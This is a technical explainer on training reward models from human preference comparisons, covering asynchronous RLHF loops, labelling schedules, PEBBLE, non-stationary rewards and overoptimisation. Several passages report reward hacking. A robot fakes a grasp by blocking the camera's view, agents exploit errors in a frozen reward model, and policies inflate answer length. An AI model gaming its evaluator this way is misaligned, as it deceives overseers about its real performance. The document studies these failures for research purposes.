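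This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with one score per answer instead of a total over steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the fit as logistic regression on reward differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The layer computes this number from the network's internal state at the answer's last token, or unit of text. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all the other tokens, so the model doesn't reward each word separately.

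Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, the undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of code does not mean the poem is better. For this reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences in reward. The constant causes less trouble in training than it did in the maze, because each answer receives it only once, regardless of length.

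Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe teams that collect labels by asking people to choose between two answers, rank several, or score answers and then rank them. Engineers often reduce all of these to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, which loses information about how large the difference was. The resulting reward models agree with people on roughly 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, while guessing would give 50 percent.

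People do not agree with each other much more often. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 73 percent among labellers in one large project and a similar rate among researchers in another, so part of the shortfall comes from disagreement in the labels. If different people's answers put A above B, B above C and C above A, no set of scores can match all three.

Lambert and colleagues note that the most common way to check a reward model is to measure how often it agrees with labels held out of its training data. Those labels usually compare answers from the same pool as the training labels, so the check doesn't measure how well the model will score the answers a policy later learns to write.

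## Running the policy, the questions and the reward model at different speeds

Comparisons collected before training cover only what the policy could do at that point. A policy that has just started learning Pong rarely returns the ball, so its clips contain hardly any long rallies, and a reward model fitted to them has little evidence of what a long rally is worth. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model while the policy trained. They ran the training, the questions and the refitting as three processes that didn't wait for one another.

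### Three loops

```
Policy, repeat:
    take the newest reward model parameters
    act in the environment for a short stretch
    compute the predicted reward of every step
    update the policy to earn more predicted reward
    pass on the trajectory

Judgments, repeat:
    pick pairs of clips from recent trajectories
    show each pair to a person
    add the clips and the answer to the database

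Reward model, repeat:
    draw comparisons from the database
    adjust the parameters to make the answers more probable
    pass on the parameters
```

Trajectories go from the policy's loop to people, the people's labels go to the reward model's loop, and the reward model's parameters go back to the policy's loop.

The policy can keep training without a person because of what its update needs. In the artificial arm of Pilarski and colleagues, the reward $r$ in the actor-critic error came from the user's keys. Here a network with parameters $\psi$ supplies it:

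$$\delta = \hat r_\psi(o,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The computer already holds everything on the right-hand side, so it can calculate $\delta$ whether the last human answer came a second ago or an hour ago. The same is true of the Atari algorithm, which adds up predicted rewards over as many as five steps before it uses $V$. If an answer is late, the update goes ahead with an out-of-date reward, because $\psi$ does not yet reflect that answer.

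A contractor needed 3 to 5 seconds for one comparison. In that time an Atari agent, running at nearly 580 steps a second, took about 1,700 to 2,900 steps. Each policy update used 80 steps, five from each of 16 copies of the game, so the policy was updated 22 to 36 times during the comparison, out of 625,000 updates in the whole run. When the answer arrives, the policy has barely changed since it produced the clips, so the delay of a single judgment does little harm.

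The contractors sometimes had to wait for new clips. According to their instructions, the server might run out, in which case they should refresh the page after a minute.

The policy waited for people once, at the start of an Atari run. Contractors compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained network, which takes 25 to 42 minutes at their usual speed. The reward model then trained on these labels for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, before the policy made its first update. Christiano and colleagues did this so that the policy wouldn't learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover.

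### The goal and the behaviour in separate networks

Leike and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating *what* to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from *how* to achieve it, which the policy learns by trial and error. Each network has its own loss and data, so each can train at its own speed. A TAMER agent had a single function for both roles, so it stopped improving when its trainer left.

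The separation also changes what a person has to know. A COACH trainer, who praises or criticises single actions, needs some idea of which actions lead to success. A contractor comparing Pong clips only has to see that the ball got past the opponent, and the reinforcement learning algorithm learns which joystick movements achieve that. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, but they think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

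With two networks, an engineer can also tell which one is failing when an agent does badly. If the predicted reward is low, the policy has not yet learned the behavior that the reward model scores highly. If the predicted reward is high but people dislike the behavior, the reward model is wrong. Leike and colleagues add that a better reinforcement learning algorithm can replace the old one without changing how people give feedback.

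The two networks still depend on each other, since the clips come from the policy. People can correct the reward model only on behaviour they have seen in those clips.

### The labelling schedule

After the first 500 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues asked for labels at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far. They lowered the rate every 5 million steps. Many early labels give the policy a good reward model to start from, and the later ones let the model adapt as the policy reaches new situations. The table shows what the smooth formula implies if the other 5,000 comparisons of an Atari run follow it exactly and the computer runs at an even speed.

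| Steps so far | Rate relative to the start | Steps between comparisons | Time between comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,400 | 4 seconds |
| 5 million | 1/2 | 4,800 | 8 seconds |
| 15 million | 1/4 | 9,600 | 17 seconds |
| 45 million | 1/10 | 24,000 | 41 seconds |

At first, the schedule requires comparisons about as fast as one person can make them. The first 5 million steps take 2.4 hours and require about 1,450 comparisons, while the last 5 million require about 200. For the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the formula used 2 million instead of 5 million.

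Real contractors followed these schedules only roughly. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven rates. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, progress was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual schedule.

The reward model processed labels much faster than new ones arrived. It typically processed one label for every ten agent steps, or nearly 60 labels a second, by cycling repeatedly through a buffer of the last 3,000. Each pass through the buffer took 30,000 steps, a little under a minute, so a new label began to affect the reward within about that time.

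The size of the buffer determines how long the reward model keeps learning from a judgment. On the schedule above, the last comparisons of the untrained policy drop out after about 16 million steps, and at the end of the run the oldest label in the buffer dates from around step 8 million. Christiano and colleagues limited the buffer so that new labels, which may cover quite different behaviour, would have enough influence, whereas Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. With a limited buffer, the model stops training on judgments of behaviour the policy stopped producing long ago, and it may score that behaviour wrongly if the policy returns to it.

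### When the labeller leaves

Suppose the only labeller of an Atari run goes away for three hours. The policy takes another 6.25 million steps, an eighth of the run. The questions stop, and pairs of clips wait unlabelled on the server. The reward model goes through the same 3,000 labels about 200 more times. Without new labels, its parameters should soon change very little, so the policy is in effect training on a fixed reward function.

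The policy improves during these three hours if the reward model scores good play correctly. But if the policy has found a behaviour that the model overrates, training reinforces that behaviour instead, for millions of steps.

When the labeller returns, any pairs chosen before the break show an older policy. In new pairs, which show the current policy, the labeller can prefer other clips to those with the overrated behaviour. Each answer is one among 3,000, so it usually takes several to lower the predicted reward for that behaviour. The policy's updates then lead it away from the behaviour.

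An absence in the first three hours of training would leave about 1,700 scheduled comparisons unlabeled, while one in the last three hours would leave only about 250. Catching up in one long sitting would not fully make up for the loss, because most of the clips would then come from one stage of the policy's development. Christiano and colleagues list such bunching of labels, along with human error and disagreement between contractors, as the possible reasons why human labels did somewhat worse than synthetic ones in Atari.

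### What the agents learned

The 700 comparisons that nearly matched the true reward in the robot tasks took less than an hour of a contractor's time. In one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus worked less well.

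In the Atari games BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the game's score. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained with synthetic labels eventually came near that level, but more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never reached it. Agents trained with 5,500 human labels often did about as well as those trained with 3,300 synthetic ones.

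The method is meant for teaching tasks that have no score, though researchers also test it on games that have one. They used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper, a simulated robot, to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of one person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand, and found the resulting backflip much less elegant. With 800 comparisons, another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars for much of the time, though changes of background confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and present the results as videos, so there is no score to compare with other methods.

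Quick updates do not help if people misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake. The team added thick white lines to the picture so people could judge depth.

### Taking turns instead

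An engineer can also run the three processes one after another, as in the protocol of Ibarz and colleagues. In each of 500 iterations, the policy trains for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model. The program then picks clips from those steps, an annotator labels them, and the reward model trains on 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons. This is one comparison per agent step, ten times the rate Christiano and colleagues used.

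A computer can supply synthetic labels immediately, but the human annotators labelled clips only about every six hours, or about once every 12 iterations. Most refits therefore used no new answers, and the policy kept training between sessions, much as it does in a run with three separate loops when the labeller is away. At this pace, a run of 50 million steps takes more than ten days. With the full schedule of 6,800 labels and the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, the first session would take about 45 minutes and the last about 5.

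If the policy stopped for every question, the 5 to 8 hours of human work in one of Christiano and colleagues' Atari runs would lengthen the 24-hour run to between 29 and 32 hours, assuming someone was always ready to answer. In practice people sleep, so training would also stop overnight.

Taking turns also has advantages, because the reward stays the same within each iteration and an experiment is easier to repeat when the order of events doesn't depend on how quickly a contractor responds. The published scores don't show which arrangement produces better agents. Ibarz and colleagues compared agents they had trained without demonstrations with those of Christiano and colleagues. Their agents scored higher in Breakout (100 against 20) and Enduro (1,600 against 0), and lower in Beamrider (3,000 against 10,000) and Q\*bert (5,800 against 13,000). But the two teams used different reinforcement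 learning algorithms and different numbers of labels, and either difference could explain the gaps.

PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, also alternates. At regular intervals, training pauses while a person answers a batch of questions. PEBBLE then refits the reward model, recalculates the rewards of its stored experience, which would otherwise be out of date, and resumes training. Hopper learned a backflip this way from 50 comparisons instead of 900. Answering 50 questions takes only a few minutes, so the pauses hardly matter.

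PEBBLE needs fewer answers partly because it reuses old experience and partly because it prepares for the first questions. An untrained robot only twitches, and a person has little reason to prefer one twitch to another. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone judges it, with the reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

where $s_k$ is the $k$-th closest to $s$ of the states the agent has already visited. The reward is high in places far from anything it has seen, so the agent learns to move about in many different ways, and the first clips show movements a person can tell apart. When Lee and colleagues added this exploration to their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, it improved on two of three walking and running tasks. This suggests that some of PEBBLE's advantage comes from better first questions and has nothing to do with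 taking turns.

Developers of language models also alternate, in rounds that can last a week.

### Choosing which clips to show

If people can judge only a few thousand pairs, the program should ideally choose the pairs whose answers would improve the agent most. The improvement expected from an answer is called the *expected value of information*. Lee and colleagues explain that nobody can calculate it in practice, because that requires averaging over everything the agent might do after the update.

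Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among their three reward networks as a substitute. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning, the variance is 0.107, and the person's answer will contradict at least one network. If all three say 50 percent, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, which may be a tie. Lee and colleagues preferred pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half, a rule that would select that pair.

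Disagreement is a rough guide, since networks can disagree about an odd event that never happens again. Christiano and colleagues call their method crude and report that it did worse than choosing questions at random in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it in Atari games. In PEBBLE's experiments, which used a computer as the teacher, both disagreement and the one-half rule beat random choice for a four-legged walker but not on two simpler tasks. Careful selection seems to help mainly on hard tasks, but three studies with mixed results are weak evidence for a general rule.

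Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, replaced the ensemble with a single reward model and an estimate of its uncertainty. After fitting the model, they use a *Laplace approximation*, which describes the weights of its last layer, about 512 numbers, with a bell-shaped distribution. The distribution is centred on the fitted values and is wide in the directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. A language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the program draws a set of weights from the distribution and picks the answer that scores highest under them. It then picks a second answer to compare with the first. A setting $\alpha$ determines whether it chooses the second answer for its strength ($\alpha = 1$), for the uncertainty about whether it would beat the first ($\alpha =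 0$), or for a mixture of both.

With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model agreed with held-out judgments 59.7 percent of the time at the best setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, and 56.1 percent when the program chose pairs at random, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 percent, now at $\alpha = 1$, and 54.9 percent. This second experiment was a single run with a different number of test questions, and random choice did slightly worse than before despite having more than twice the data, so part of the large gap is probably due to chance. Cercola and colleagues picked the best setting by its test score, which inflates its advantage, but every setting they tried beat random choice in both experiments. They used another reward model in place of human judges and did not evaluate the language model trained on these rewards. Their results show that the program can learn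 more from each answer, but not yet that this leads to a better policy.

### The other meaning of "asynchronous"

Christiano and colleagues call their training asynchronous because the policy, the human judgments and the reward model do not wait for each other. Engineers also use the word for updates within the policy's training loop. In A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), for example, several copies of an agent update shared parameters whenever each is ready. Christiano and colleagues used the synchronous form, A2C, on Atari, so all 16 copies of the game had to finish their five steps before the policy changed, but they did not have to wait for human judgments.

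In work on language models, "asynchronous" usually has this narrower sense. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, start from the usual procedure, in which the policy writes a batch of answers, a reward model scores them, and the policy learns from the scores before it writes the next batch. Writing and learning run best on different software. One popular program for generating text wrote answers 12 times as fast as a popular training program did. If each task has its own processors and the two take turns, half of the hardware is always idle. Noukhovitch and colleagues run both tasks at once. While the current version of the policy writes a batch, the policy learns from answers that its previous version wrote.

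| | Christiano and colleagues | Noukhovitch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | Training the policy, judging clips, refitting the reward model | Writing answers, training the policy |
| What can be out of date | The reward | The answers the policy learns from |
| Reward model during the run | Changes with new human labels | Stays fixed |
| Main benefit | Training continues while people are slow or absent | Processors spend less time idle |

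Training a policy on its older answers can worsen the results. Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy write between 1 and 64 batches at a time before learning from them, so with more batches, the last ones came from a more outdated version of the policy. With PPO, the standard algorithm in RLHF, one and two batches gave similar results, but larger numbers gave progressively worse ones. The results worsened least with online DPO, in which the reward model picks the better of two answers and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Using a larger policy also reduced the decline, but using a larger reward model did not.

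The team trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters on answers from the model's previous version, which took 38 percent less time than the synchronous method. With both methods, a judging model preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones 57.2 percent of the time. On school mathematics problems, training took 129 minutes instead of 218, with practically the same accuracy. (The paper's figure of 68 percent faster refers to speed; the time fell by 41 percent.) In the mathematics experiment, a program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it did not, so there was no reward model and no person whose judgments could arrive late. Tulu 3, an open language model released in the following months, was trained with the same one-version delay.

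## Training a policy while its reward changes

In Christiano and colleagues' runs, the reward was *non-stationary*: the reward model changed while the policy was learning from it, so the same behaviour could earn different rewards at different times. After an update to the reward model, the replay buffer still holds rewards from the old model, and the value function's predictions are still based on them. The update may also shift the scale of the rewards, and a policy that has stopped trying alternatives may never find the behaviour that now earns the most reward. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found training with a learned reward less stable and more variable than training with the true one, though the average result was similar. They did not measure how much of this came from changes in the reward and how much from errors in it.

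### One stored step

Suppose a replay buffer holds a step that an earlier reward model scored at 1.0. The discount rate is 0.99, and the value network currently puts the next state at 10. An off-policy algorithm trains its estimate for the step towards a *target*, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$r + \gamma V(s') = 1.0 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$$

People have since marked this behaviour down, and the new reward model gives it −0.5, so the target should now be 9.4. If the buffer keeps the old rewards, the algorithm trains towards 10.9 when it draws an old copy of the step and towards 9.4 when it draws a new one. With nine old copies for every new one, the estimate settles near 10.75.

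Relabelling the step replaces its reward of 1.0 but leaves the next state's estimated value of 10, which the network learned from the old rewards. Suppose that estimate came from a behaviour that earned 0.1 per step indefinitely, since 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and that the new reward model gives this behaviour −0.05 per step. The next state is then worth −5, and the correct target is −5.45. Relabelling lowers the target by only 1.5, when it should fall by 16.35.

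The value network's own updates have to remove the rest of the error. In this example, each full round of updates removes 1 percent of the remaining error, so halving it takes 69 rounds. An algorithm that adds up five rewards before it uses $V$, as the Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues did, needs about 14 rounds. This is a slow case because the agent never leaves the behaviour whose reward changed.

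Ibarz and colleagues kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. They computed their targets from a copy of the value network, which they refreshed every 8,000 steps, or about 12 times between reward updates. In the slow case, 12 refreshes would remove 11 percent of the error with one-step targets and 30 percent with three-step targets (they used a mixture of the two). Most of the error would remain when the next reward model arrived, so it helps if successive reward models differ only slightly.

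If every value is 15 too high, the agent still ranks its actions correctly. In an actor-critic algorithm, however, the error $\delta$ is 0.15 too low at every step, so each action looks slightly worse than expected until the critic corrects its values. Errors that differ between states do more harm, because they can draw the policy towards states whose values are still out of date.

Normalisation can shift all rewards by the same amount even when people's preferences have not changed. Ibarz and colleagues set the average reward over all labelled clips to zero. As the agent improves, better clips are added and raise the average, so the same play earns less than before. With a discount rate of 0.99, a drop of 0.05, one standard deviation on their scale, lowers the value of continuing that play forever by 5. They also tried algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns, which should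 have been less sensitive to the reward's scale, but could not stabilise the training. PEBBLE passes its reward model's output through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, so at the same discount rate all correct values lie between −100 and 100.

### Learning only from fresh experience

Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods because the reward changes during training. These methods keep no old experience, so later updates don't use old rewards. The critic still lags behind the changing reward, as described above. Because the agent uses each step only briefly, it has to collect many more steps than it would with a method that reuses old experience.

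On-policy learning can reinforce only actions that the policy tries, so it does not help a policy that has stopped exploring. In a batch of 80 steps, the size used for Atari, an action with a probability of 1 in 100 comes up in most batches, but one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 comes up in about 1 batch in 125. If people start to prefer the rarer action, the reward model may score it highly long before the policy takes it.

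An *entropy bonus* counteracts this by paying the policy for staying varied. The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With four actions, the policy's entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. If the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01, the first policy receives 0.012 more per step than the second. This difference is too small to outweigh a clear difference in reward, but it slows the policy's loss of alternatives that score about the same.

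For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far one update can change the policy. TRPO relies on this limit for adequate exploration, but they explain that the policy may explore too little when the reward is changing. So they added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, or 0.001 for the Swimmer robot, and otherwise kept settings that work for ordinary rewards. None of their ablation experiments, which removed one component at a time, tested training without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

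### Recomputing the rewards of old experience

Ibarz and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm and did not store rewards in the replay buffer. Each entry holds the observation, action, discount and next observation. The current reward model computes the rewards whenever the algorithm draws a batch, so they are never out of date.

PEBBLE stores rewards but recomputes all of them after each update to the reward model. This gives the same targets as scoring entries when they are drawn, so the choice depends mainly on which method takes less computation. Ibarz and colleagues' agent drew 32 entries every four steps, or 800,000 between reward updates, while relabelling a full buffer would have taken a million computations. PEBBLE drew up to 1,024 entries for each update to its agent. At one such update per step, scoring entries as they were drawn would take about 20 million computations over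 20,000 steps. Relabelling everything collected in the first 200,000 steps would take only about 200,000.

A buffer that stores no rewards can still store priorities calculated from old ones. Ibarz and colleagues' algorithm drew an entry more often if its target had differed more from the network's estimate, and it recalculated this priority only when it added or drew the entry. Suppose the difference was 0.01 under the old reward and is 1.5 under the new one. Priority grew with the square root of the difference, so the entry's chance of being drawn is about a twelfth of what it should be until the algorithm next draws it.

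In *in-context* reinforcement learning, a sequence model adapts to a task using a record of past behaviour in its input, while its parameters stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that a trajectory that was optimal before the reward changed can mislead such a model afterwards, especially if the model learned to imitate histories with high returns.

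### PEBBLE's results

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that maximises entropy as well as reward, which encourages the policy to keep exploring. For the two-legged Walker and the running Cheetah, feedback sessions took place every 20,000 steps. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons, the teacher answered 140 per session. At that rate the budget runs out after ten sessions, and the policy can train on an unchanging reward from then on.

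Relabelling also lets PEBBLE use the steps from its initial exploration phase as training data for the task. Once a reward model exists, PEBBLE replaces the exploration rewards of those steps with the model's predictions.

Most of the experiments used synthetic labels. On Cheetah, Walker and a four-legged robot, Quadruped, PEBBLE used 1,400 of these labels to match SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method, built on the on-policy algorithm PPO. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, but with far more labels. Two of these tasks used up to 50,000, which would take a person 42 to 69 hours at 3 to 5 seconds each.

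An ablation on Quadruped isolates the effect of relabelling, which the comparison with Preference PPO does not, because the two methods also differ in their learning algorithm, exploration phase and choice of questions. Over ten runs with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. This is good evidence that old rewards harm an off-policy learner, though it comes from one task and a teacher that made no mistakes.

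The researchers also trained agents themselves, taking at most an hour per behaviour. They used 200 comparisons to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg and 50 to teach a cart to swing a pole. An agent trained on Walker's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Using 200 human comparisons, the researchers produced a gait that used both legs.

### A fairer comparison

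*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave PEBBLE and the on-policy method the same exploration phase and the same rule for choosing questions. It tested both on Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks, with six simulated teachers. One teacher was always right, one gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and one chose randomly with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. The others skipped poor pairs, declared ties between similar clips, or gave more weight to the end of a clip.

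PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot arm. This supports reusing old experience with updated rewards, since the obvious alternative explanations no longer apply. However, the on-policy agents had an entropy bonus of zero in both B-Pref and the PEBBLE experiments, so they lacked the one adjustment that Christiano and colleagues had made for a changing reward. The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings for each task, so the missing bonus is less likely to explain the whole gap.

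Both methods often did poorly with the teachers who gave wrong answers. Relabelling does not prevent this, because it applies the reward model's errors as well as its corrections to all past experience. The timing of the labels mattered less. Asking more questions early, more questions late or the same number each time made no large difference in most environments, which gives little support to the declining schedule that Christiano and colleagues used.

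Ibarz and colleagues tested more directly whether a changing reward harms training. They took the reward model from a finished run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen model did not produce significantly better results in any of the nine games, and they concluded that joint training "is not intrinsically problematic". The test is imperfect because the new agents exploited errors in the frozen model in three games, which would hide any benefit of a fixed reward. Joint training became unstable when the policy and the reward model shared parameters, or when the researchers copied parameters from the policy into the reward model.

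### When joint training converges

The earlier example also shows why a policy may never catch up with its reward. Suppose every reward rises by a small amount $\Delta$ before each round of value updates. With a discount rate of 0.99, the correct values rise by $100\Delta$ each time, and a round then removes 1 percent of the gap. If $e_k$ is the gap after round $k$,

$$e_{k+1} = 0.99\,(e_k + 100\Delta)$$

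The gap stops growing at $9{,}900\Delta$, so a drift of only 0.0001 per round leaves the values almost 1 too low for as long as it continues. The gap closes only if the changes in reward shrink towards zero, so proofs of convergence have to control these changes. For example, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) bounds the change in the reward's parameters between successive iterations in order to show that the value function converges.

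A more general approach treats joint training as a *bilevel* problem, with one optimisation inside another. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward, and the outer problem finds the reward that best explains people's judgments of that policy's behaviour. With $x$ for the reward's parameters and $\theta$ for the policy's,

$$\min_x L\big(x,\theta^*(x)\big), \qquad \theta^*(x)\in\arg\max_\theta J(\theta,x)$$

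Here $J$ is the expected return with an entropy term, and $L$ is the average loss $\ell$ on labelled pairs of trajectories from the policy $\theta^*(x)$. Changing $x$ affects $L$ in two ways:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell \sum_t \nabla_x \log \pi_{\theta^*(x)}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the steps of both trajectories. The first term is the ordinary fit to the labels, and Christiano and colleagues train their reward model with this term alone. The second term arises because changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the clips that people judge.

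Calculating the second term directly requires the inverse of the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every policy parameter. For a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid it by using a known formula for the best policy when the objective includes entropy:

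$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is the weight on entropy. The gradient of $\log\pi^*$ is the difference between the gradients of $Q$ and $V$, divided by $\tau$. An algorithm can estimate the gradients of $Q$ and $V$ much as it estimates values, by summing discounted reward gradients instead of discounted rewards.

The formula also shows how entropy smooths the policy's response to a new reward. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and an update swaps these values. A policy that always takes the better action switches completely, while with $\tau = 1$ the probability of the first action only falls from 52.5 to 47.5 percent.

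Saxena and colleagues prove that the number of samples their algorithm needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error it tolerates, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ in the best earlier result. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many samples instead of a thousand. All these proofs depend on assumptions that deep networks may not satisfy.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Why it may fail |
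|---|---|---|
| Finite numbers of states and actions | Four earlier analyses listed by Saxena and colleagues | Joint angles and motor forces vary continuously |
| One best set of policy parameters for each reward | One earlier analysis | Two gaits can be equally good, and different parameters can give the same policy |
| The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition: the outer loss is flat only where it is lowest | The best earlier result | Losses of deep networks can have other flat points |
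| The best policy the network can represent is close to the one in the formula | Saxena and colleagues | A small network may represent it poorly |

Saxena and colleagues remove the second and third assumptions. The fourth leaves an error in the gradient unless the network can represent every policy of the required form. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) analyses a related bilevel method for language models and assumes that the policy's loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). This assumption makes the proof easier but does not generally hold for neural networks.

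Saxena and colleagues' algorithm also differs from the runs described earlier in that it makes many policy updates for each reward update and then compares new trajectories from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues' reward model, by contrast, changed continually and kept learning from up to 3,000 older labels. The theory makes it plausible that slow, shrinking reward updates lead to a stable result, but it does not guarantee one for the systems people have built.

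### Networks that stop adapting

Even with correct rewards and slow updates, a network can lose some of its ability to learn. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes agents that overfit their early experience and then fail to adjust to new data. Researchers first attributed this to the early data, but more recently they have looked for measurable causes inside the network, such as units that no longer respond to any input or parameters that have grown very large. One remedy is to reset some of the parameters during training.

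In *DAPPER*, a study of four-legged walking robots, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) take this remedy to its limit by training a new policy from scratch after every reward update and asking people to compare its clips with those of earlier policies. They argue that a policy that continues from its predecessor keeps behaving like it, so it explores too little to make full use of an updated reward, and its clips look too similar for people to compare.

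With the published settings, each new policy trains for about 4.9 million simulated steps before people answer ten questions. This makes sense if simulated steps are easier to get than people's time, but it would be impractical on a physical robot. Kadokawa and colleagues report that DAPPER needs fewer questions than previous methods, particularly when the behaviours are hard to tell apart. DAPPER also trains a second network to predict which pairs people can distinguish. This prediction has 60 percent of the weight in the policy's reward, so the reduction in questions cannot be credited only to training each policy from scratch.

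The reward model can also stop learning. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes robot experiments in which a reward model learned from demonstrations until step 400,000 and from comparisons after that. When the loss changed, the gradient fell almost to zero, and new comparisons barely changed the reward model. An engineer who saw only a steady reward might mistake this for convergence. The paper's method keeps the reward learned from demonstrations fixed and trains a separate correction to add to it, using comparisons from the start. This performed far better than fine-tuning the original reward model.

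In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found the opposite failure when they adapted trained robots to people's preferences about style. With few comparisons, the updated reward model overfitted them and the robot could no longer do its original task, which they call *catastrophic reward forgetting*. To prevent this, they add small low-rank matrices to the original reward model to represent the new preferences. For a layer of 256 by 256 weights, a rank-4 addition has 2,048 parameters, compared with 65,536 in the layer itself, which leaves much less room to overfit a few comparisons. In simulation and on real robots, this method adjusted the style, and the robots could still perform the task.

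## What happens when the reward model is frozen

Freezing the reward model avoids most of the difficulties of a changing reward. Stored rewards stay correct, the critic's estimates can adjust to the reward, and new comparisons cannot overwrite what the model has learned. But the policy keeps changing after the freeze, and it can move towards behaviour that nobody has compared. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the predicted reward then almost always goes up, while the results improve by people's standards for a while and then often get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

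### How training finds the errors

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead a policy. Suppose 100 behaviours are equally good, and the model's score for each contains a random, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a policy learns the behaviour with the highest score, the model overrates that behaviour by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 behaviours, the average error is about 3.9.

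Real behaviours also differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of it is. If the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, a behaviour with predicted reward $\hat x$ has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

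If the true reward and the reward model's random error have equal variances, half of the predicted advantage is real. For example, if a policy's predicted reward rises from 2 to 4, its true reward rises from 1 to 2 on average. The error makes the average gain smaller than predicted, but never turns it into a loss.

Gao and colleagues expect the losses to come mainly from errors outside the labelled data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and it will keep doing so for answers far longer than any that people compared. They have seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

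### Labels from the start only

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The agents performed poorly, even though the Atari version of this test used nearly as many synthetic labels as the normal method (5,000 compared with 5,500).

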